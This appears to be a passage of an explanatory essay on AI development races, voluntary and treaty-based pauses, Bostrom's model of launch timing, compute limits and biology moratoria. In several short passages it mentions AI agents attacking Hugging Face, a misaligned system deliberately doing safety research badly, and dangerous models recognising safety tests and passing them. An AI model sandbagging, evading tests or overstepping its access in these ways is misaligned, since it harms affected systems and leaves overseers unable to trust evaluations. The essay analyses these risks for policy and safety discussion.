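In general, when everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If B's capability were 0.7, A's lead would shrink to 0.1, its safety level would fall to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%. If enmity were 0.3 or less in the original example, A would be completely safe.

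Armstrong and his co-authors also derived formulas for the average risk when chance determines each team's capability. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
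| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In these cases, more teams and more enmity make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, teams take fewer risks when nobody knows who is ahead. By this logic, OpenAI's decision to publish figures showing how good its models are could make the race more dangerous. But developers also need information to check whether others are keeping an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

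The model has no option to stop, but one is easy to add. Suppose A has a capability of 0.8, B has 0.7, and enmity is 0.5. If A races, it wins with a safety level of 0.2, so its expected value is 0.2. If A withdraws, B has no rival and can be completely safe, which is worth 0.5 to A. A should therefore stop, even for purely selfish reasons.

If there is also a third team, C, with a capability of 0.6, A's withdrawal leaves B and C racing each other. B leads by only 0.1, so the chance of disaster stays at 80%, and A has given up its own chance of success without making anyone safer. This is a simple version of Anthropic's argument, and it depends on how close the remaining competitors are to one another. If C had a capability of only 0.3, B would lead by 0.4, and A's withdrawal would cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 20%.

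A real developer could not make this calculation with any confidence. Nobody knows the probabilities, and a developer that underestimates the danger may be careless even without a rival. The model also assumes that safety work always puts a team at a disadvantage, though customers may prefer a safer product. And it has each team choose only once, when one company's decision to stop could change what the others do.

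### Safety research and the ability to stop

The race model assumes that winning is valuable, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether racing is in anyone's interest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every kind of intellectual work. The paper is mainly about countries, but much of its reasoning also applies to companies.

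Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the usual argument for racing, which treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people who hold this view underrate the dangers of a race, including nuclear instability, misuse and loss of control, so they lower what each side gets if both race from 2 to 1.

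That change alone would not stop anyone from racing, because 1 is still better than nothing. They add that the winner's prize may be smaller than it looks, since a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project, and that one side's restraint can make the other's more likely. They also mention, without including it in their numbers, that human extinction may be worse than losing to a rival. If so, the value of both sides racing could fall below zero, and holding back would then be better even against a rival that races.

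Their argument most relevant to Anthropic's policy concerns safety research and borrows a simple picture from Carlsmith. A developer's safety range is the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and its capability frontier is the level it has reached. Safety research raises the safety range, while ordinary AI research raises the frontier. The developer uses tests and audits to detect when the frontier is about to pass the safety range. This warning is of little use unless the developer can then stop.

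Much of what Anthropic now promises is warning of this kind. A Risk Report could show that the company's safeguards were inadequate for its next model, and in a close race Anthropic would have no commitment to act on that finding. Anthropic hopes that publishing such gaps will help bring about better laws. That may happen, but the company itself says that governments have acted slowly on AI safety while AI has advanced rapidly.

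Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race leaves researchers less time to use each generation of models for safety work before the next one replaces it.

Supporters of faster development reply that researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to find this persuasive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Since models worth studying now exist, the case for hurrying to build them is much weaker.

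### Calls for restraint in September 2026

Early that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for restraint. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had a shared set of safety standards. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

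Voluntary slowdowns of this kind would not require everyone to stop at once. OpenAI had paused part of its training that summer without waiting for its competitors. But Pachocki did not say how much of a slowdown would be enough, and competitors would have to agree on what counts as adequate safety to set shared standards.

Amodei published his essay about a week later. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding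 with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that the second would need government help because some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Competition law is a likely obstacle, since it generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed that AI should slow down. Altman discussed a voluntary joint pause with his staff, going further than Amodei, whose proposal did not include halting training. But agreeing that everyone should slow down does not settle who goes first. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will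 not take advantage.

Investors add to the pressure. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's essay. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale, so companies do not always follow commercial incentives. Still, a chief executive who sincerely wants to slow down may have to explain to shareholders why a competitor has a better product.

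Dave Karpf draws a stronger conclusion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the competition at the time. Karpf doubts that companies racing for customers and investment should set the pace. His criticism holds even if Amodei is sincere. A leading company would find it easier to accept rules that preserve its lead, and competitors may suspect this even if the rules are good.

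### Fourteen days

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, acting alone, also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. During the delay, staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory.

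He also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This is a limited version of Howard's rule, without his condition that everyone else should have access to the model. The wait gives staff some time to examine a new model before it influences its successor. They can still use older models for the research, so progress does not have to stop in the meantime.

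Amodei thinks the law should require a much longer wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the difference. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that people are six generations of models away from losing control of AI. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that moment by 84 days, while the waits Amodei recommends would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

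Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would provide roughly a year to a year and a half, while six of Anthropic's 14-day waits would provide less than three months. Häggström chose the number six only for illustration. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step, and says the company may lengthen it.

The six-week delay is harder to dismiss because Anthropic had just gone public and was competing closely with OpenAI. It evidently believes that it can stop some work alone for a few weeks without losing its position. Its collective action argument is therefore a better reason to refuse an indefinite pause than to refuse a 60-day wait.

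### Whether to stop anyway

On 18 November, critics signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), they objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop unilateral pauses. The signers included Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, along with some people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

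Such a varied group presumably did not agree on what Anthropic should do instead, but the charge of inconsistency is serious. Anthropic's defence is that it changes the industry from within. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. He admits that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic can set a good example from second place too, and that its example includes racing towards superintelligence.

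If companies do respond to what their recruits want, they should also respond to resignations. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Resignations can draw public attention, and they deprive the companies of skilled labour. But the people most likely to follow his advice are also the most likely to object to a dangerous run, and OpenAI's September guidelines rely on senior staff who are willing to use a veto.

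The wider argument is about a strategy nicknamed SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander opposes making it the main aim. He would prefer a pause that everyone joins, including governments, as he repeats in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). His second choice is a pause that the companies most concerned about alignment arrange among themselves. If both fail, he wants to keep open the option of having the more careful companies build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safer before less careful competitors catch up.

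Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this last plan amounts to an ordinary race, since each company thinks it is the responsible one and speeds up to stay ahead of the others. The objection is strong because competitors see only the speed and cannot verify the intentions. But it does not show that stopping alone would work, and in the three-team example above, stopping alone made no difference.

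Geoffrey Irving proposes a middle course in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). A company could stop all its frontier training runs, invite others to follow, and start again if they did not. It would move its researchers to alignment work and products rather than dismiss them. It could also define the pause to suit its own organisation, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that fits every competitor. If nobody joined, the company would lose some time but keep most of its competitive position, unlike a company that stopped for good.

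Irving recognises that the condition is difficult to apply. Competitors might say they had paused but continue in secret, or they might slow down for other reasons, so the company would have to decide on ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working. He notes that companies don't usually act on such evidence. Outside evaluators working in each company could make the evidence clearer, which is a good reason to have them in place before anyone tries such a pause.

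## Nick Bostrom's model of when to pause

Irving's conditional pause and Amodei's waiting periods do not specify how long developers should wait, or at what stage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to calculate both. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, credits Bostrom with introducing many people to the idea of superintelligence and its risks. Yet Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case against a long delay, because he allows for a high risk of extinction and still finds that waiting for decades would usually be a mistake.

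### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, a world without superintelligence is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die. Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health, so during each day of delay, people die whom it might have saved.

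He therefore compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, which people can refuse to play. In his analogy, humanity is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it will bring many healthy years. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die in the meantime.

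In the simplest version of the model, humanity either launches a superintelligence immediately or never does. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and could expect to live for around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

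(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. The calculation also assumes that 1,400 years are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40, and few people would risk the rest of their lives for a 3% chance of living that long. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to a critic that he had shown only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, and that he had not meant to call that level of risk acceptable.

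### How long to wait for safety research

In the next version, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when another year of research would save no more lives than the wait would cost. Bostrom's formula for the waiting time implies that this happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the speed at which research reduces the risk. Suppose research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, so that a risk of 50% becomes 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Then r is about 0.105, and the formula gives a risk of 19%. At that level, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch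 and gained centuries of life. Waiting would therefore deprive about 2% of people of those extra centuries, which roughly offsets the reduction in risk.

Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions. He discounts the future, counting each year of life as worth 3% less than the year before. This favours waiting, because most of the years gained from a successful launch are far away. He supposes that life after the launch would be twice as good, which favours launching sooner. He also assumes that each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many, which again favours waiting. The table shows the best waiting times when research removes 10% of the risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

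| | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With discounting | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With a better life after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With extra years worth less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The changes are modest here but much larger when safety research is slow. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year and the starting risk is 50%, the best wait is zero on life expectancy alone and 29 years with discounting. It is zero again when life after the launch is twice as good, and 4.4 years when extra years are worth less. Nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces the risk, so a precise waiting time means little, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He is more confident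 in the general pattern, which is that long waits make sense mainly when the risk is very high and research is slow but still useful. If research is fast, the launch soon becomes fairly safe, and there is no reason to wait for research that doesn't reduce the risk.

The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. His model has 2.5% of people dying each year, because it converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate. Most people are much less likely to die this year than they will be in a given year of old age. With a death rate of 0.8%, people would wait under the formula until the risk was about 6% instead of 19%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the right figure for a long wait is in between.

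### Fast to the threshold, then a short pause

So far, the model assumes that safety research goes at a constant pace. Bostrom thinks it will speed up once a superintelligence is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the real system and use its abilities to help them. But researchers will soon solve the easiest problems, and progress will slow again.

In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, the system becomes available after five years, and until then research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 50%, it falls to 39% by the time the system is available. For the next 3.6 months, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year, which brings it down to 27%. The rate drops to 25% for the following year, and the risk falls to 20%. The best time to launch is then, after a pause of 1.3 years. The rate is only 5% for the next five years and 2% after that, and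 waiting those five years would only bring the risk down to 16%.

Bostrom also asks what would happen if people could speed up the work that comes before the pause. With the same starting risk, it would be best to get the system at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. The launch would come five years sooner, but with a 26% risk instead of 20%. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if the starting risk in this scenario were 80%, it would be better not to hurry.

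The pauses are short largely because of Bostrom's assumptions about the pace of research. Across the eight scenarios, each with seven levels of starting risk, some pause is best in 44 cases. In 32 of them, the pause ends exactly when Bostrom assumes research slows down. He gives good reasons to expect a burst of progress, but no evidence that it would last 1.3 years. If researchers needed ten years to understand the system, a much longer pause would often be best under the same method.

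Progress in medicine could also make a longer pause worthwhile. If people already had the low death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would bring, the best pause in the five-year scenario would be 6.3 years instead of 1.3. One reader complained that Bostrom admits such progress could change the timing considerably but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He considers this another reason to pause late.

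Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A policy that gives priority to the worst off would therefore favour a shorter wait. This assumes that the worst off would get the new treatments. Another reader objected that average life expectancy would hardly change if only billionaires got them.

A badly designed pause could also do harm. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Research could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI would advance suddenly once the pause ended. Governments might enforce the pause through an oppressive system of control, or never lift it. Some of these are ways a pause could fail to happen, as one critic of the paper noted, and careful design might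 prevent them. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he finds a short pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up.

### Counting future generations

Critics of the paper mostly attack its standpoint. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that people alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, since many also want their children to be happy and do not want the world to end. He argues that Bostrom's surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences.

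Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, though it may be one part of a more complex ethical view. He adds that concern for family also gives people a reason to hurry if they want their parents to live longer. But this does not answer the point about wanting humanity to continue, which he leaves for possible later work.

Even a little concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. One reader recalculated the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer for those who come later. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%, and they could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

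Bostrom himself once argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should put safety ahead of speed. He reasoned that an advanced civilisation could support an enormous number of happy lives across the universe. Each year of delay would prevent some of those lives, but extinction would prevent all of them.

As a rough calculation, suppose civilisation could flourish for a billion years. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth, so the cut would be worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom noted in 2003 that utilitarians with a person-affecting view would have to modify his conclusion, and in the newer paper he shows how large that change can be.

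Delay can also harm future generations, because something other than AI might destroy civilisation during the wait. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against these other dangers. Suppose they have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, while the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a tenth annually. Waiting is then worthwhile for about 22 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1%. Under Bostrom's basic model, people would launch immediately, because 10% is already below its 19% threshold. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he worried that selfish people would accept even greater risks.

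The choice of standpoint therefore matters at least as much as the estimate of the risk. From either standpoint, considering only whether people live or die also leaves out how good their lives would be. One commenter feared that a few powerful people might align a superintelligence to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A longer life might then be worse for the victims than no life at all.

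### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Bostrom would pause when a superintelligence is ready to launch, but Joe Carlsmith would prefer to stop sooner. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety work radically but cannot take over, given the precautions people have in place. He thinks this is a particularly good stage at which to hold back AI development if people can do so only for a limited time. An earlier pause would give researchers less help from AI, and a later one would mean working with systems that could disempower humanity.

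Carlsmith's argument relies on a safety range and a capability frontier, concepts that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrowed from him. Recursive self-improvement pushes the frontier forward, and Carlsmith wants a second loop in which safe AI systems extend the safety range so that more capable systems can be used safely. He considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI for this purpose, but AI could also strengthen computer security, watch for other AI systems that have escaped, and help countries check that their rivals are keeping an agreement. If AI accelerated only capability research, the frontier would probably soon move beyond the safety range.

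Developers may already have entered the sweet spot. AI agents have beaten human researchers at fixing known alignment failures, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from able to take over the world. But Carlsmith worries that developers might fail to get good safety work out of an AI, or to judge the quality of that work, and that a misaligned system might deliberately do the work badly. He examines automated alignment research in another essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*.

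The sweet spot might also not exist. A commenter on *AI for AI safety* says that treating capability as a single quantity is an obvious but reasonable oversimplification. A system could become dangerous at hacking before it was much use for alignment research. Developers would then have no level at which AI was both helpful enough and weak enough. Carlsmith suggests that better precautions, such as making the world's computers harder to attack, could widen the sweet spot.

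Developers would also have to use the opportunity. In October 2025, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours introduced an interview with Ajeya Cotra by noting that AI companies planned to redirect resources to safety at the critical time. None had promised to devote a specific share of its AI labour to it. Carlsmith has since left the funder Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character at Anthropic, which will have to decide how much of its own AI labour to devote to safety.

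### Whether developers could stop in time

Bostrom's strategy and Carlsmith's both require developers to recognise the right place to stop and to stop there. If nothing marks the threshold, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, a developer could pass it by accident. The sweet spot would also have to be wider than the step from one model to the next. If it covered only six months of progress, an eight-month jump like Claude Mythos Preview's could take a developer past it.

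Bostrom's last model includes safety tests. A system with an 80% risk of catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time, and developers use the results to decide whether to launch. In the five-year scenario, testing extends the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

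These tests assume that a dangerous system cannot hide its risk. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a risk of 5% or 80%. If it passes one test without disguising its behaviour, the chance that it is the dangerous kind falls from 50% to 17%. But if the dangerous kind recognises tests and always passes, that chance is about 51% after the test, so the developer has learned almost nothing. This is a practical concern because Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on tests that it recognised.

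Another problem is that Bostrom's model assumes AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so researchers can study a finished superintelligence during the pause without any danger from it. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a system can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

Suppose that in the five-year scenario, each month of working with the system also carries a 1% chance of losing control. Leaving aside ordinary deaths, people have a 61% chance of surviving if they launch immediately, 70% if they pause for 3.6 months and 68% if they pause for 1.3 years. The added risk makes the best pause much shorter, but this is hardly a reason to launch sooner. If a system is dangerous even to study, that is a reason to stop before building it, as Carlsmith would. Developers could build it and leave it switched off, but they would lose much of the benefit of having it.

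Developers also have to be willing to stop despite pressure from competitors. Bostrom says it is unclear which company is ahead, and puts the leader's advantage at a few months. That lead might be enough for the first 3.6 months of rapid safety progress, but probably not for 1.3 years. The table shows the risk at launch in the five-year scenario, again starting from 50%, if developers carry out only part of the plan.

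| | Pause for 1.3 years | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry and get the system at once | 26% | 50% |
| Take the normal five years | 20% | 39% |

Hurrying adds six percentage points to the risk if the pause happens and 11 if it doesn't. Without the burst of research during the pause, waiting is better than launching immediately at this starting risk, according to Bostrom's figures. When research goes at a steady pace and extra years are worth less, the best wait is 4.4 years if research removes 1% of the risk each year and 8.4 years if it removes 10%. At such a high risk, the case for hurrying therefore depends on a pause that competitors could prevent. At a starting risk of 5% or less, hurrying is better in most cases in the model, even without a pause.

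Carlsmith thinks plans to race ahead and pause only at the last moment "justifiably invite skepticism", partly because racing creates its own momentum. He also doubts that people should wait until the end to show any restraint, since early pauses could give them practice and make later ones easier. OpenAI's experience supports this view, because the company discovered only after its first pause that its new safeguards still had a gap. A developer that had never paused before would have to find such gaps when it already had a superintelligence on its computers.

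## A draft treaty to halt work towards superintelligence

A developer that plans to pause near the threshold may fail to notice it, or may keep going because a competitor does. A treaty could in principle solve both problems by setting a limit well below the suspected danger and applying it to everyone. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published the full text of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing systems. They accept that the political will does not exist yet, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

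### From an open letter to a treaty

The draft followed two public appeals from the Future of Life Institute. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on shared safety rules. If the laboratories refused, governments were to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

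No leading laboratory paused, and Musk started his own AI company the same year. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Yudkowsky thought it asked for far too little, because solving alignment might take decades.

Instead of a six-month pause, the statement of October 2025 asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had signed the 2023 letter, also signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the letter. The statement did not explain how a ban would work, and Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to show what one could look like.

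Lawmakers in Britain and the United States proposed bans on superintelligence within weeks of each other in September 2026, as Perrigo reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Stan reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) that more than 70 members of the British parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel and to seek an international agreement. The government declined to support the bill.

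The American proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any AI that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which arguably describes some systems already on sale. The bill also bans systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the forbidden traits.

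Scher and colleagues define superintelligence more narrowly, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But nobody could safely test for that ability, so their treaty bases its limits on something inspectors can measure before training starts.

### The computing limits

The draft measures a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, it uses. The rules become stricter as the number rises.

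| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer must disclose its code and data beforehand, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. They deliberately set the main limit low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models. The treaty's technical body could also make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical AI or self-driving cars.

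Suppose a company wants to train a model for 30 days on 1,000 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia:

1. At the reduced numerical precision that developers often use in training, one H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume that the company gets half of this, or 10¹⁵.
2. The 1,000 chips together then perform 10¹⁸ operations a second.
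3. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the whole run takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ × 10⁶, or 2.6 × 10²⁴, operations.

The run is 2.6 times the largest size allowed and would pass the limit on its twelfth day. A frontier developer with 100,000 of these chips would pass it in less than three hours. The treaty would therefore require the leading companies to stop building frontier models altogether.

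### Keeping track of the chips

With 16 H100s, the same run would take about two years to reach the limit. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a facility that its government has declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, but companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were.

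New chips would be fairly easy to track, because very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think it would be easy to locate a data centre with 100,000 H100s, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

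This leaves a gap, because on the arithmetic above, 100 hidden chips could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than four months. A violator with so few chips would still be far from the frontier, since a run a hundred times larger, at 10²⁶ FLOP, would take more than 30 years. So verification would work best against the largest projects, which are also the most dangerous as long as training methods stay the same.

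Inspectors would also need to know what the registered chips were doing. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so inspectors could require slow cables. The draft also allows cameras, measurements of electricity use and permanent inspectors. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Security features built into the chips could eventually make many visits unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues expect good ones to take two to five years to develop.

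### Limits on research

Better training methods would gradually make these limits less effective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an August paper from the same institute, reports other estimates as high as a sixtyfold improvement each year. The smallest banned runs are a hundred times the size of the largest unmonitored ones. At a threefold improvement each year, an unmonitored run could do the work of a banned one after a little over four years. At a sixtyfold improvement, it would take about 14 months.

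The draft therefore also restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international office would decide which projects were prohibited and which could continue under supervision. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on AI for particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

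Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. To enforce their proposed restrictions, governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. This may be feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them, and probably only hundreds of people are crucial to frontier development. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for former Soviet weapons scientists from 1994.

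A few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect. It would also be hard to separate permitted research from prohibited research, since a better way to train a medical model might work just as well for a general one. A cautious agency would probably restrict a good deal of harmless work.

A newer problem is that AI does some of the research. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they did not think that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. But by August 2026, Claude was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. Interviews with human researchers would not reveal what thousands of AI agents were working on. The treaty would now probably have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, and Scher and colleagues concede that controlling use is much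 harder.

### How two moratoria in biology ended

Biologists have twice stopped some of their own research because of what it might release. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The committee was worried about giving bacteria new toxin genes or antibiotic resistance, and about joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The request was not binding, but scientists generally followed it.

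The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they estimated to be more dangerous. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists kept a ban on some of the most dangerous experiments, such as copying DNA from highly infectious organisms. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the conclusions into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur.

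In the other case, the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading between mammals through the air. It did so in October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories. It also asked researchers who already had government funding for such work, or were funded elsewhere, to pause voluntarily. Some projects later received exemptions. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for proposals to create or use viruses that could cause a pandemic.

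The DNA moratorium ended when scientists had agreed on practical ways to contain the danger, while the virus pause ended with a procedure for deciding which risks to accept. AI developers could set up a review procedure fairly quickly, but they have no containment method equivalent to using bacteria that cannot live outside the laboratory. Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions only after alignment researchers had been solving problems successfully for years and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the system.

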